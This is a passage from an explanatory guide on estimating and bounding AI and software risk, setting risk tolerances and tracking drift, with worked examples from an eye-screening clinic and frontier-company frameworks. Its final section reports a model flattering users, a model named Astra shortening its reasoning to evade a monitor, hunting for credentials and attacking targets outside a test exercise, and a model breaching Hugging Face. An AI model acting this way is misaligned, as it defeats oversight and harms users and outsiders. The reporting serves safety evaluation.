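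Measuring a death rate takes much longer than bounding it. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet would have to record about 96 deaths, or (1.96 / 0.2)², to estimate the rate to within 20%. At the human rate, that means 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same 100 cars. Derek Jones (2025), in the mailing-list post *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, called the 400 years "just silly" because 100,000 cars driving an hour a day could do it in 14. He is right about the years, but a larger fleet would still have to drive the same number of miles, and it would expose more people to the cars while their safety is unknown.

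Waymo had almost reached the 275 million miles by the end of June 2026, having driven 271.3 million without a human driver. If those miles had included no deaths, the upper bound on the death rate would be 1.10 per 100 million miles, about equal to the 2013 human rate. A single death would raise it to 1.75. The human rate also covers every kind of road, including motorways, so it is a poor benchmark for cars that drive mainly on city streets.

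The evidence on serious injuries is far stronger because they are more common. Waymo reports 0.01 crashes per million miles involving a serious injury or death, against 0.21 for human drivers. Its percentages imply three such crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. The upper bound for three events is 7.75 / 271.3, or 0.029 per million miles, which is about a seventh of the human rate. The count could rise because Waymo excludes crashes from this category until it has obtained the police report.

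The human rate is an estimate too. Waymo adjusts it to reflect the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also assumes that 32% of human crashes with any injury go unreported. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body funded by car insurers, describes its own check in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). In the study, *Rise of the machines*, researchers read descriptions of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. Waymo's cars had 1.28 such crashes per million miles over about 50 million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

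Splitting the data by city leaves much smaller samples. Benzinga (2026) reports that Waymo's crash rate was 76% below the human rate in Phoenix but 4% above it in Austin, where the lead researcher considered the sample too small to support a conclusion. The institute's president described the cars as safer "on a limited scale". Quartz (2026) adds that the cars use only roads the company has already mapped. Crash rates also omit other harms, such as when a car blocked an ambulance during the San Francisco blackout.

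### Why very high reliability is out of reach

Some systems have to be much safer than a car. Littlewood and Strigini cite a requirement that critical systems in airliners fail catastrophically less than once per billion hours. This requirement is reasonable, since it still leaves a fleet of 1,000 aircraft with about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

They then ask what failure-free running can prove. For an observer with no earlier evidence, the chance that a program which has run for t₀ hours without failing will run for another t hours is:

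t₀ / (t₀ + t)

Setting t equal to t₀ gives one half, so after 1,000 hours without a failure, there is an even chance of a failure within the next 1,000. For an even chance of a billion hours without a failure, the observer would first have to watch the system run for a billion hours without one, which would take about 114,000 years.

Butler and Finelli reach the same conclusion in a different way. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, the average wait for its first failure is about 1.14 million years. With 10,000 copies tested at once, the average wait would still be about 114 years.

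Fixing faults doesn't close the gap either, because the common faults show up first and the rest are rarer. In one program that Butler and Finelli examined, 98% of inputs still failed after programmers removed the first bug, and 0.08% failed after they removed five more. If that trend continued, the program would meet the airliner target once 23 bugs had been removed, but the last bug alone would take 340,000 years to appear.

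Despite these results, ordinary tests can still measure some risks, such as the eye system's 44 harms per 100,000. Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, and that those who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for its most demanding safety level, but acknowledges that it is hard to demonstrate ultra-high reliability that way.

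### Prior evidence

Before an airliner enters service, engineers know how it was designed and how similar aircraft have performed, as well as how many hours it has flown. It is hard to decide how much confidence the design and the record of similar aircraft should add. Littlewood and Strigini consider a developer whose last n products all met their target. With no prior knowledge of the developer's success rate, the chance that the next product will meet its target is (n + 1) / (n + 2). After eight successes out of eight, that is 90%, which leaves a 10% chance of failure. This calculation assumes the new product is like the old ones.

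In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) count an expert's doubt about a claimed failure rate as part of the risk. Suppose an expert is 99% sure that a system fails no more than once in 100,000 uses. In the worst case, the remaining 1% is the probability that the system always fails. The chance of failure on the next use would then be just over 1%, about a thousand times the claimed rate.

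Testing can remove much of that doubt. A system that always fails would not survive 1,000 clean trials, and the worst remaining possibility is one that fails about once in 1,000 uses. It would pass such a test 36.8% of the time, and the system the expert believes in would pass 99.0% of the time. Weighting the two gives:

(0.99 × 0.990 × 0.00001 + 0.01 × 0.368 × 0.001) / (0.99 × 0.990 + 0.01 × 0.368) = 0.000014

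This gives an estimate of 1.4 in 100,000 from only 1,000 trials. But the estimate depends almost entirely on the expert's 99% confidence, and the tests provide little evidence of whether that confidence was justified. If she was really only 80% sure, the same calculation gives about 10 in 100,000.

### Accelerated testing

A tester can sometimes feed a system inputs much faster than it receives them in use. Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test a system to the airliner standard at ten inputs per second. A flight-control program already receives inputs at that rate in use, so the test saves no time and takes over a million years. The test would take 1.3 years for a system that receives one input a day, and 16 days for a system that receives one a month.

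Accelerated testing assumes that the test inputs match those in real use and that somebody can judge the answers as fast as the system produces them. The eye system could probably process 300,000 photographs in about a day, but if a specialist needed one minute to confirm each grade, checking them all would take 5,000 hours. Running the software faster also doesn't test whether human readers can keep up with referrals.

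### Extrapolating from the worst outputs

Language models add a complication because their answers vary between attempts. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five small models. When they took only the most predictable answer to each request, Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of them harmfully. When they sampled 10,000 answers per request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

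An automated judge labelled the answers, and with 10,000 samples per request, even rare mistakes matter. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, 63% of requests would seem to produce a harmful answer even if none did. Another model, Olmo-3-7B, reached only 17.9% under the same judge, which suggests that the judge's mistakes are too rare to explain the 74%.

To avoid taking so many samples, Angell and colleagues altered the model's internal numbers to make harmful answers more common, then corrected for this by importance sampling, as in the earlier driving example. With 500 samples they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000, whereas 500 harmless answers from the ordinary model would only support an upper bound of 3/500, or 0.6%. The method needs access to the model's internals, and the altered model has to fail in the same ways as the original. Harmless rewording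 of a request could shift the probability by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one wording is a poor guide to the probability for another.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) account for the variety of requests by estimating the probability p that each test request produces the unwanted behaviour. They convert each probability into a score, −ln(−ln p). The highest scores tend to rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of requests, so they fit a line through the top ten and extend it to the number of requests expected in use.

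In an invented example, the worst of 100 requests succeeds one time in 10⁶ and the worst of 1,000 succeeds one time in 10⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. A straight line in the scores means that it shrinks by a third again with every further tenfold increase:

| Number of requests | Exponent | Chance that the worst request succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
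| 10,000 | 2.67 (forecast) | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1.78 (forecast) | 1 in 60 |

A tester who took one answer to each of the 1,000 requests would almost certainly have seen no failures.

When Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the truth. Forecasts of the chance of at least one harmful output across all requests were less accurate, and those made from 1,000 requests were typically off by a factor of about 20. Forecasts this rough can separate a negligible problem from a likely one, but they can't support a figure as precise as 44 in 100,000.

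The method assumes that the requests a system receives in use come from the same distribution as those in the test, and that the ten highest scores lie on the straight part of the line. Attackers violate the first assumption whenever they learn from their failures. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts only up to about 1,000 times the size of the test, so a forecast for billions of requests relies on the line staying straight far beyond the range they checked.

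### Hard test cases and real rates

Like a catch rate, a failure rate depends on the mix of cases in the test, so a tester who deliberately chose hard cases has to reweight the results to match the mix in use. Suppose the clinic's detector missed 2 of 100 obvious faults and 34 of 100 lookalikes in its test. The raw miss rate is 36 in 200, or 18%. In use, three-quarters of the unfamiliar photographs are obvious faults and the rest are lookalikes, so the real rate is 0.75 × 2% + 0.25 × 34% = 10%. Using the raw rate would nearly double the estimated harm from missed photographs.

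The tester can't make this correction for cases whose frequency in use is unknown, such as those an attacker invents. Results on such cases can still show that a failure is possible and how the system behaves when it fails. DNV recommends stating the assumptions alongside any bound so that others can challenge them. This is good practice here because the assumed mix of cases can matter as much as the test results.

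### When no probability can be defended

Some risks have no usable frequency. Srivastava gives misuse as an example, because the number of attempts changes in response to the system and its safeguards. For such cases, *R-BED* calls for a stress scenario, in which the organisation assumes that a severe but plausible event happens, lists its assumptions and works out the loss.

A software update could silently switch off the eye system's detector, and nobody can say how likely that is. About 40 photographs a week fall outside the system's limits. If the system accepted them all and 20% led to harm, eight patients a week would be harmed until somebody noticed. With a monthly audit, the total could reach 32 or more. A daily check with ten known bad photographs would probably limit the total to one or two, so the clinic can tell that the check is worthwhile without knowing how often updates go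 wrong.

The probability should then be recorded as unknown. Srivastava's rule is that residual risk must be given as an upper bound or explicitly marked as having no estimate, and never silently treated as zero. Nobody has yet tested the *R-BED* specification in practice, but this rule addresses a real weakness of the product. If a tester leaves out a risk because she has no number for it, the total is the same as if she had entered zero.

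## Setting a risk tolerance and deciding whether the system meets it

The eye clinic has an estimate of 44 harms per 100,000 photographs and an upper bound of 60, but it can't call either figure acceptable until someone decides how much harm to tolerate. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), a chapter of its framework, says that laws, industry norms and the organisation's own priorities can influence this risk tolerance, and that organisations should define a reasonable one where no guideline exists.

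In older industries, the regulator often sets the risk tolerance. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, note that the US Federal Aviation Administration, not the aircraft makers, decides how often catastrophic accidents may happen. With AI, the developer or the organisation using the system usually decides. For the eye system, the health service that pays for screening seems a better choice to set the tolerance than the vendor, who benefits from a high one.

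### Forms a tolerance can take

The most direct way to state a risk tolerance is as a rate of harm, such as aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours. The unit determines whether the number of harms allowed rises with use. If the clinic doubles its intake, a limit of 50 harms per 100,000 photographs allows twice as many harms, while a limit of 50 harms a year still allows only 50.

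A rate also doesn't distinguish 100 accidents that hurt one person each from one accident that hurts 100. A frequency-number curve does, by setting a maximum acceptable frequency for accidents that hurt at least a given number of people. A city might accept ten robotaxi accidents a year that injure at least one person, one every ten years that injures at least ten, and one every 1,000 years that injures at least 100. Here, each tenfold rise in the number of people injured cuts the permitted frequency by a factor of 100. The curve suits fleets because one shared fault can affect many cars at once.

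A tolerance can instead be a comparison with people or with the system already in use. This avoids having to name an acceptable number of harms, but it requires measuring the baseline. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, warn that developers often compare AI systems with human or automated systems that nobody has formally certified. If the baseline performs poorly, showing that the AI system is no worse provides little reassurance.

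Some tolerances ban an outcome. Ziosi and colleagues give the safety goal that "no single failure shall cause loss of life". Testing can't show that a system meets such a tolerance, since even 3,000 trials without a failure only support a failure rate below about 1 in 1,000. The evidence has to come from the system's design. For example, a software agent with no access to the payment service can't use it to send money, however badly it behaves.

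The last common form is a capability threshold, a level of ability at which a developer must add safeguards or stop. One example is the ability to help someone with a basic science education make a biological weapon. The threshold describes what a model could help someone do, so it is only a proxy for how often harm would follow.

### Three rules from safety engineering

The "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) rule divides risk into three bands. According to Ziosi and colleagues, in the UK nuclear industry a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Between those limits, the operator has to keep reducing the risk until further reductions would cost far more than they are worth.

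The eye clinic could apply the same reasoning to its own improvements. Halving the detector's miss rate would prevent about 20 harms a year. If that cost £40,000, or £2,000 per harm prevented, the clinic should do it even when the system already meets its limit. A perfect fallback would prevent fewer than four harms. If it cost £4 million, or over £1 million per harm prevented, the clinic could reasonably decline.

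European transport regulation uses a rule called GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good". Under this rule, a new system may introduce no more risk than the existing state of the art. Suppose human graders working without the eye system cause 70 harms per 100,000 photographs. An AI system that causes 60 would satisfy GAMAB, although it would exceed a fixed limit of 50.

Minimum endogenous mortality starts from the natural death rate of older children, the age group least likely to die. The European railway standard EN 50126 puts that rate at 2 in 10,000 per year. It allows a new technical system to add at most a twentieth of that, or 1 in 100,000 per person per year, because people are exposed to many technical systems at once. For someone who takes 500 robotaxi trips a year, the limit is one death per 50 million trips.

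### The eye clinic's decision

Suppose the health service sets a tolerance of 50 harms per 100,000 photographs, counting only harm from photographs beyond the system's limits, and requires 95% confidence that the system meets it. The central estimate of 44 is within the tolerance, but the upper bound of 60 exceeds it.

The upper bound should decide, because the central estimate takes no account of how little testing lies behind it. Two misses in 20 tests would also give an estimate of 44, but with an upper bound of 116. The clinic hasn't shown that the system is too dangerous either, since the matching lower bound is about 31. A sensible rule therefore has three outcomes:

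- If the upper bound is at or below the tolerance, the system passes.
- If the lower bound is above the tolerance, the system fails.
- If the tolerance lies between the bounds, the evidence can't settle the matter, and the system stays out of use until it can.

More testing could settle it. With the clinic's other rates held fixed, a miss rate of m leads to 400 × (0.01 + 0.99m) harms a year. If the detector keeps missing exactly 10% of the test photographs, the bounds fall like this:

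| Tests | Misses | Upper bound on miss rate | Upper bound on harms per 100,000 | Tolerance of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 28.3% | 116 | Not met |
| 200 | 20 | 14.2% | 60 | Not met |
| 1,000 | 100 | 11.70% | 50.3 | Just missed |
| 1,200 | 120 | 11.54% | 49.7 | Met |

So about 1,000 tests bring the bound down to the tolerance, and 1,200 bring it just below. Rounding 50.3 down to 50 would change the tolerance after the fact.

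A detector with a true miss rate of exactly 10% will miss 120 or fewer of 1,200 photographs only slightly more than half the time, so the clinic would also need some luck. It would take about 4,000 tests to give such a detector a 95% chance of passing. The clinic has to choose the number of tests before it starts.

The decision also depends on which harms count toward the tolerance. The estimate of 44 leaves out the 49 harms a year from mistakes on familiar photographs. If the tolerance of 50 covered both, the total would be 93, and no amount of extra testing would be likely to show that the system meets the tolerance.

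### What the clinic can do about a result it doesn't like

NIST's *Manage*, part of its guidance on using the framework, lists four responses to a risk: mitigating, transferring, avoiding or accepting it. Insurance transfers risk and may compensate patients, but it doesn't reduce the number harmed. The clinic has four options that are more useful than insurance.

The clinic can test the system on more photographs, but it would take about seven months to receive 1,200 that are beyond the limits. It would probably have to borrow some from other clinics, and those might not resemble its own.

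It can narrow the use by excluding some photographs. Suppose one site with an old camera supplies 10,000 of the 100,000 photographs but 600 of the 2,000 beyond the limits. Excluding that site leaves 1,400 of 90,000 photographs beyond the limits. If the detector does equally well on the remaining photographs, the upper bound falls from 60 to about 47 per 100,000. Human readers would then have to grade the site's 10,000 photographs, or 40 per working day.

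Strengthening the fallback has limited effect, because most of the harm comes from photographs that never trigger it. Even if readers graded every referral in time, the upper bound would be about 57. A stricter detector threshold would help more, though it would also cause more needless referrals. If it halved the misses to 10 in a fresh set of 200 tests, the upper bound would drop to about 37.

Finally, the clinic can refuse to deploy the system. NIST holds that when risks are unacceptable, development and deployment should cease "in a safe manner" until the organisation can manage them. But refusing also does harm if the present service is worse. If the true rates are 70 harms per 100,000 for human graders and 44 for the system, each year of delay results in 26 more harms. That is a good reason to finish the tests quickly, and perhaps to run a limited trial with readers checking every grade,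 but a weaker reason to skip the tests, since the system's true figure might be 60 or more.

### Why the tolerance comes before the results

An organisation that has seen its results can change the verdict while keeping its risk tolerance at 50. With 20 misses in 200 tests, lowering the confidence level from 95% to 70% reduces the upper bound from 60 to 49.5, so the system passes. Leaving out minor injuries could also make it pass. The clinic therefore has to record in advance which harms count, the unit, the confidence level, the number of tests and who will decide.

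Writing a tolerance down also lets other people check it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) argues that a company without an explicit tolerance still has one, because its choice of safeguards implies some level of acceptable risk. But outsiders can't see that level or notice when the company raises it.

NIST expects risk tolerances to change as systems and norms do, and its guidance recommends reviewing them regularly. If a clinic learns that a missed tumour is more dangerous than it had assumed, it should lower its tolerance. It should make any change before the next round of tests, record the reason, and not apply a looser tolerance to results it already has.

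### Tolerance for the most capable models

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies that sign it to set criteria for accepting risk. According to Ziosi and colleagues, the criteria must include a safety margin that allows for changes in the source of the risk (such as a model gaining abilities after its assessment), weaknesses in the assessment, and safeguards that somebody might get round. The code lets a company express its risk estimates as ranges of probability and of damage in euros, or in words such as "moderate" or "critical", so a company can comply without stating a numerical tolerance.

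Stelling and colleagues assessed the published safety frameworks of 12 companies, mostly in their 2025 versions. All 12 scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance, and none expressed it as a combination of probability and severity. Several quantified severity. xAI, for example, used a figure of more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism, but gave no tolerance for losing control of a model.

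OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet the EU code and Californian law, covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses in a single incident. Its own safety policy, *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (2025), sets a far higher threshold for severe harm, which Stelling and colleagues quote as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

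A risk tolerance has to specify a probability as well as a severity. Two companies could both define catastrophe as more than 50 deaths, while one accepts a 1 in 100 chance of it each year and the other accepts 1 in a million. Their tolerances would differ by a factor of 10,000 even though they define catastrophe the same way.

OpenAI uses tiers of ability instead of a probability. It sets three tiers for each of three types of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; and loss of control. It sets no tiers for harmful manipulation, where it thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. A model reaches the top tier for cyberattacks if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. OpenAI decides whether a model has reached a tier by "holistic judgment" of all the evidence.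 It won't deploy a model whose residual risk exceeds acceptable levels, but it doesn't put a figure on those levels.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) also relies on capability thresholds. For each one, it recommends that developers across the industry make a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm won't become significantly more likely, or that their models won't cause it. Anthropic analyses the remaining risk from its own models in a report and explains whether the benefits justify that risk. The chief executive and a designated officer make the decision. If they rely heavily on the argument that other companies' models are just as risky, the board and an outside trust must also approve the report.

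| Rule or framework | What has a number | What rests on judgement |
|---|---|---|
| US aviation | One catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours | Whether the evidence supports the estimate |
| UK nuclear industry | 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million per plant per year | What is reasonably practicable between the limits |
| EU code of practice | No required level of risk | The company's criteria and safety margin |
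| OpenAI, for legal compliance | Severity: more than 50 deaths or $1 billion | The acceptable probability, and whether a model has reached a tier |
| Anthropic | One capability threshold: AI progress at double its earlier rate | Whether an argument is strong, and whether benefits justify the risk |

OpenAI's judgement can be cautious in practice. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that OpenAI could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in its Astra model. The company's governance framework describes treating a model as past a threshold when the evidence can't exclude that possibility. Uncertainty therefore counts against the system, as it does when using the upper bound at the eye clinic. However, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework after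 the Astra finding and after another unreleased model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

### Should frontier companies state a number?

Some researchers want frontier AI companies to set explicit limits on risk, as aviation does. Ziosi and colleagues describe a proposal in which a developer would argue that the probability of its system causing a catastrophe stays below an agreed threshold for as long as the system is deployed. Stelling and colleagues favour stating the maximum acceptable probability and severity of harm, then using these to set paired limits, so that if a model's abilities reach one measured level, its safeguards must reach another.

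A numerical risk tolerance would make a company's choices easier to challenge and tie its safeguards to actual harm. Capability thresholds often leave out conditions outside the model, such as how many people are trying to misuse it. If the number of competent attackers doubles, the risk may double even though the model's abilities haven't changed and it is no closer to the threshold.

Anthropic argues for relying on judgement on the grounds that AI is changing too fast for anyone to specify in detail which tests and safeguards will be adequate, and that fixed lists of controls for future models proved too rigid. The risk is also hard to quantify, because there is no record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate a rate, and forecasts of even ordinary harmful outputs can be off by a factor of 20. A company that announced a risk of 1 in 100,000 would therefore be claiming more precision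 than its evidence supports.

That is a good objection to precise estimates, but a weaker one to a numerical tolerance. A company can say it will accept no more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of a particular disaster each year, and then admit that it can't yet show the risk is that low. Readers would at least learn how far the evidence falls short.

Companies could also put numbers on the parts of their risk tolerance that they can measure. Stelling and colleagues suggest limiting how often attackers get past a model's safeguards, for example to below 1% of attempts, and found no company that had set such a limit. A tester could support that figure by making 299 independent attempts that all fail. The result would hold only for attacks like those in the test, so the company would still need to use judgement about new ones.

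### Who bears the risk

The average rate of harm can meet the tolerance even when one group's rate far exceeds it. Suppose 10,000 of the clinic's 100,000 photographs come from patients with cataracts, and those patients suffer 22 of the 44 harms. Their rate is 220 per 100,000, more than four times the tolerance, while everyone else's is about 24. A variant of GAMAB makes this problem worse by allowing an organisation to add risk in one place if it removes at least as much elsewhere.

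The clinic can fix this by setting a limit for each group as well as for the average, much as the minimum endogenous mortality principle limits the risk to any one person. This takes more testing. If the clinic needs 1,200 tests for each of five groups, it needs 6,000 in total. The clinic also has to guess which groups matter, so it will probably miss some.

A related objection is that the people who benefit from a system may not be the ones it harms. During the San Francisco blackout, robotaxi passengers had chosen to use the service, but the patient waiting for a delayed ambulance had not. A company that weighs total benefits against total harms could justify almost any risk to outsiders if enough customers gained.

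Refusing a system can harm outsiders too, since pedestrians benefit if driverless cars crash less often than human drivers. So the trade-off is unavoidable, but a limit can constrain it. Under ALARP, the operator weighs costs against safety only below the upper limit, and in normal circumstances no benefit justifies a risk above it. The people exposed to the risk should also have a say in setting that limit. Ziosi and colleagues mention proposals for public input and for panels that represent different interests. Almost none of the companies that Stelling and colleagues assessed had committed to seeking outside guidance on their risk tolerance.

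### When a developer can move its own limit

The best-known case is Anthropic's. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without safeguards that would "keep risks below acceptable levels". The company dropped that commitment in February 2026, explaining that the overall risk depends on every developer, and that if careful companies paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace of development.

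The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the change broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, were also critical at first but became more positive. They note that the old policy already let Anthropic lower its safeguards if competitors lacked similar ones, and that it gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. They would rather have an honest policy than a promise the company wouldn't keep. They still worry that Anthropic sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

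Anthropic at least explained its changes and keeps a public log of them. Stelling and colleagues found less visible revisions at Google DeepMind and xAI. Google DeepMind had defined one threshold as "substantially accelerating" AI research, with doubling the 2020–2024 rate as an example. The next version removed the example and referred only to "historical rates". xAI replaced "would" with "may" in several commitments. Neither company clearly justified its changes, so outsiders can't tell whether the companies had learned something or simply wanted more flexibility.

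Google DeepMind's revision also allowed the company to justify deploying a model because it adds little to the risk from competitors' models. Total risk can still grow under this rule. If each new model is allowed to be 10% riskier than the last one on the market, ten releases can make the risk 2.6 times as high. But a fixed limit that binds only one company may just drive its customers to a less careful competitor.

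A limit that applies to every company would deal with both problems, and only a regulator can impose one. Anthropic argues that third parties should ultimately decide which safety arguments are adequate, and Williams and Freund think this position means it should push harder for regulation. Existing law is only a partial solution. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its published framework, but the developer still writes the framework. The threat of fines may even discourage developers from setting numerical limits, since it is easier to prove that a company exceeded a limit of 1% than that it failed to act "as appropriate".

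## How safety evidence goes out of date

Suppose the eye clinic runs the 1,200 tests, gets an upper bound of 49.7 harms per 100,000 photographs and puts the system into use. That result applies to one version of the software with one set of settings, and to the photographs the clinics were sending at the time of the test. Drift is change over time in the inputs, the system or its use that makes earlier test results less applicable.

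### When the inputs change

The clinic's estimate assumes that 2% of photographs lie beyond the system's limits. If more patients with cataracts start coming for screening, that share could rise to 3%, even though the model is unchanged and the detector and the fallback work as well as before.

| Per 100,000 photographs | 2% beyond the limits | 3% beyond the limits |
|---|---|---|
| Beyond the limits | 2,000 | 3,000 |
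| Missed by the detector (10%) | 200 | 300 |
| Caught, but not graded in time (1%) | 18 | 27 |
| Failures of either kind | 218 | 327 |
| Patients harmed (20%) | 43.6 | 65.4 |

The central estimate rises from 44 to about 65, and the upper bound from 49.7 to about 75, so the system no longer meets the tolerance of 50. The clinic could easily overlook this. If the system gets 5% of familiar photographs and 60% of unfamiliar ones wrong, as in the earlier example, its overall error rate rises only from 6.1% to about 6.7%.

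Safety evidence stays valid for longer when a system passes by a wider margin. At a bound of 49.7, the result holds only until the unfamiliar share reaches 2.01%. With the stricter detector threshold, which lowered the bound to about 37, it would hold until the share reaches 2.7%.

Real inputs can shift by more than this. *From prediction to practice* describes a model that predicts which hospital patients will miss an MRI appointment. Prostate scans made up 2% to 3% of appointments in the years its training data came from, and nearly 10% by the end of the project. The model's most useful predictor was the entry "None Given" in the field for the appointment's reason, and it became much rarer. In a 13-month live test, the model's AUROC was 0.61, down from 0.65 in validation.

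In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) followed four AI systems at one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months after deployment. Nobody changed the models, their thresholds or their intended uses during that time.

| What the system predicts | AUROC before deployment | AUROC after six months | Calibration slope before | Calibration slope after six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
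| A: transfer to intensive care | 0.82 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.71 |
| B: sepsis | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.69 |
| C: a diagnosis in outpatients | 0.84 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.85 |
| D: a bad outcome within 30 days of a scan | 0.86 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.89 |

The calibration slope compares predicted probabilities with what happened. A slope of 1 is right, and a slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme. With no other calibration error, a slope of 0.71 means that patients with a predicted risk of 80% have an actual risk of about 73%, and those with a predicted risk of 5% have an actual risk of about 11%. These figures come from multiplying the logarithm of the predicted odds by 0.71. A hospital that acts only above a fixed risk would treat the wrong number of patients, even if the system still ranked them in roughly the right order.

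Calibration also worsened first. In the first six months, system A's AUROC fell by only 0.01 while its calibration slope fell to 0.88, so a hospital that watched only AUROC would have noticed the decline late. Missing and delayed inputs, such as laboratory results still pending when the model ran, tracked the decline more closely than changes in patient demographics did. Data from four systems in one organisation can't establish the cause, but missing and delayed inputs are a plausible one because they leave the model with less information.

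A model's inputs don't drift at a steady pace. In *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model*, Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026) replayed five years of records from a children's hospital in Perth, Australia, through their model, which gives each arriving child a probability of admission. The sum of the day's probabilities predicts how many beds the hospital will need. Without retraining, the average error grew from 2.7 beds a day in 2019 to 10.6 in 2024, at a hospital that admits about 38 children a day. The mix of patients stayed fairly stable until 2021 and changed sharply from January 2022, as COVID-19 spread through the region. A hospital that checked the model at the end of 2021 and found little change would have had no warning of the shift that began the next month.

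Retraining the model every month kept the average error at 2.7 beds over the five years. It also produced about 60 new versions, and a safety test of the first version doesn't automatically cover the later ones.

A model's score can fall even if the model hasn't got worse. *A machine learning framework for predicting healthcare insurance claim denials* reports that its model's PR-AUC score was 0.881 over the first month of testing and 0.777 over the full year. But insurers denied a smaller share of claims over the year (33.0%) than in the first month (44.8%), and PR-AUC tends to drop when the predicted event becomes rarer. AUROC, which isn't affected in this way, fell by only 0.035.

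The best-known figure on ageing models comes from Vela and colleagues, who found in 2022 that performance declined in 91% of 128 combinations of model and dataset. *High Time for Pathology AI* warns that this is not the share of deployed tools that will degrade, and describes decline as a risk rather than a certainty.

### When the system changes

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because the model had become excessively flattering. The company's pre-release tests had looked good, but none was designed to measure flattery.

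Newer updates also improve some behaviours and worsen others. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 improves on Sonnet 4.6 on most measures of alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend), but is slightly easier to corrupt with harmful standing instructions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes replaying 54,218 of the company's own coding tasks with the new model and its predecessor. Astra's actions received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and the older model's received 73, but Astra was flagged more often for searching for passwords and other credentials. A tester who had cleared the older model on credentials couldn't have assumed that the result still held for Astra, even though Astra was better overall.

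A change in the model can also make evidence about its safeguards obsolete. OpenAI monitors its models partly by reading the reasoning they write before they act. Astra's reasoning contains incriminating information less often than its predecessor's did. When testers simply told Astra that a monitor was present, it sometimes shortened its reasoning enough to evade a monitor that read only that reasoning. Such a monitor would therefore probably have a lower catch rate on Astra than it had on the previous model.

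Safety evidence can go out of date when only the instructions change. The UK government's AI Security Institute gave Astra hard cybersecurity exercises in a simulated environment where internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled out using it. A company that tests an agent with a rule like this and later removes the rule could raise the failure rate from 0.4% to 12% without changing the model.

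Fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of examples, changes the model's internal numbers. So does compression, which stores those numbers less precisely to make the model cheaper to run. Either could move the scores of unfamiliar photographs past the detector's fixed threshold without changing the eye system's accuracy on ordinary ones. If the miss rate rose from 10% to 20%, the estimated number of harms would rise from 44 to 83. Checking accuracy alone wouldn't reveal this, because *One Model, Many Behaviors* found that accuracy is a poor guide to detection.

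Even an unchanged model can give worse answers if the software that runs it is faulty. In September 2025, Anthropic described three such faults that had degraded Claude's answers over the previous weeks. At the worst point, one of them sent 16% of requests for one model to the wrong kind of server. The company's regular evaluations had not detected the problem.

Customers of an AI company may not learn when its system changes. In *Evaluation Blindness*, Bajaj (2026) counts a provider's unannounced updates as a form of drift. Bajaj also examined 36 public incidents of many kinds involving AI systems. In 53% of them, no alarm went off, and only an audit, a complaint or a manual review revealed the failure. Incidents that reach courts and regulators are not a random sample, so the true share could be quite different. Bajaj also cites a case in which a system's accuracy stayed between 0.86 and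 0.88 over five rounds of evaluation while the variety of its outputs shrank by a factor of 6.5.

### When the use changes

A system can be deployed to users it was never tested on. When the insurance study kept 24 of 123 healthcare providers out of training, the model's PR-AUC on claims from those providers was 0.677. It was 0.777 on later claims, almost all of which came from providers the model had seen. The higher figure probably overstates how well the model would work for a new practice.

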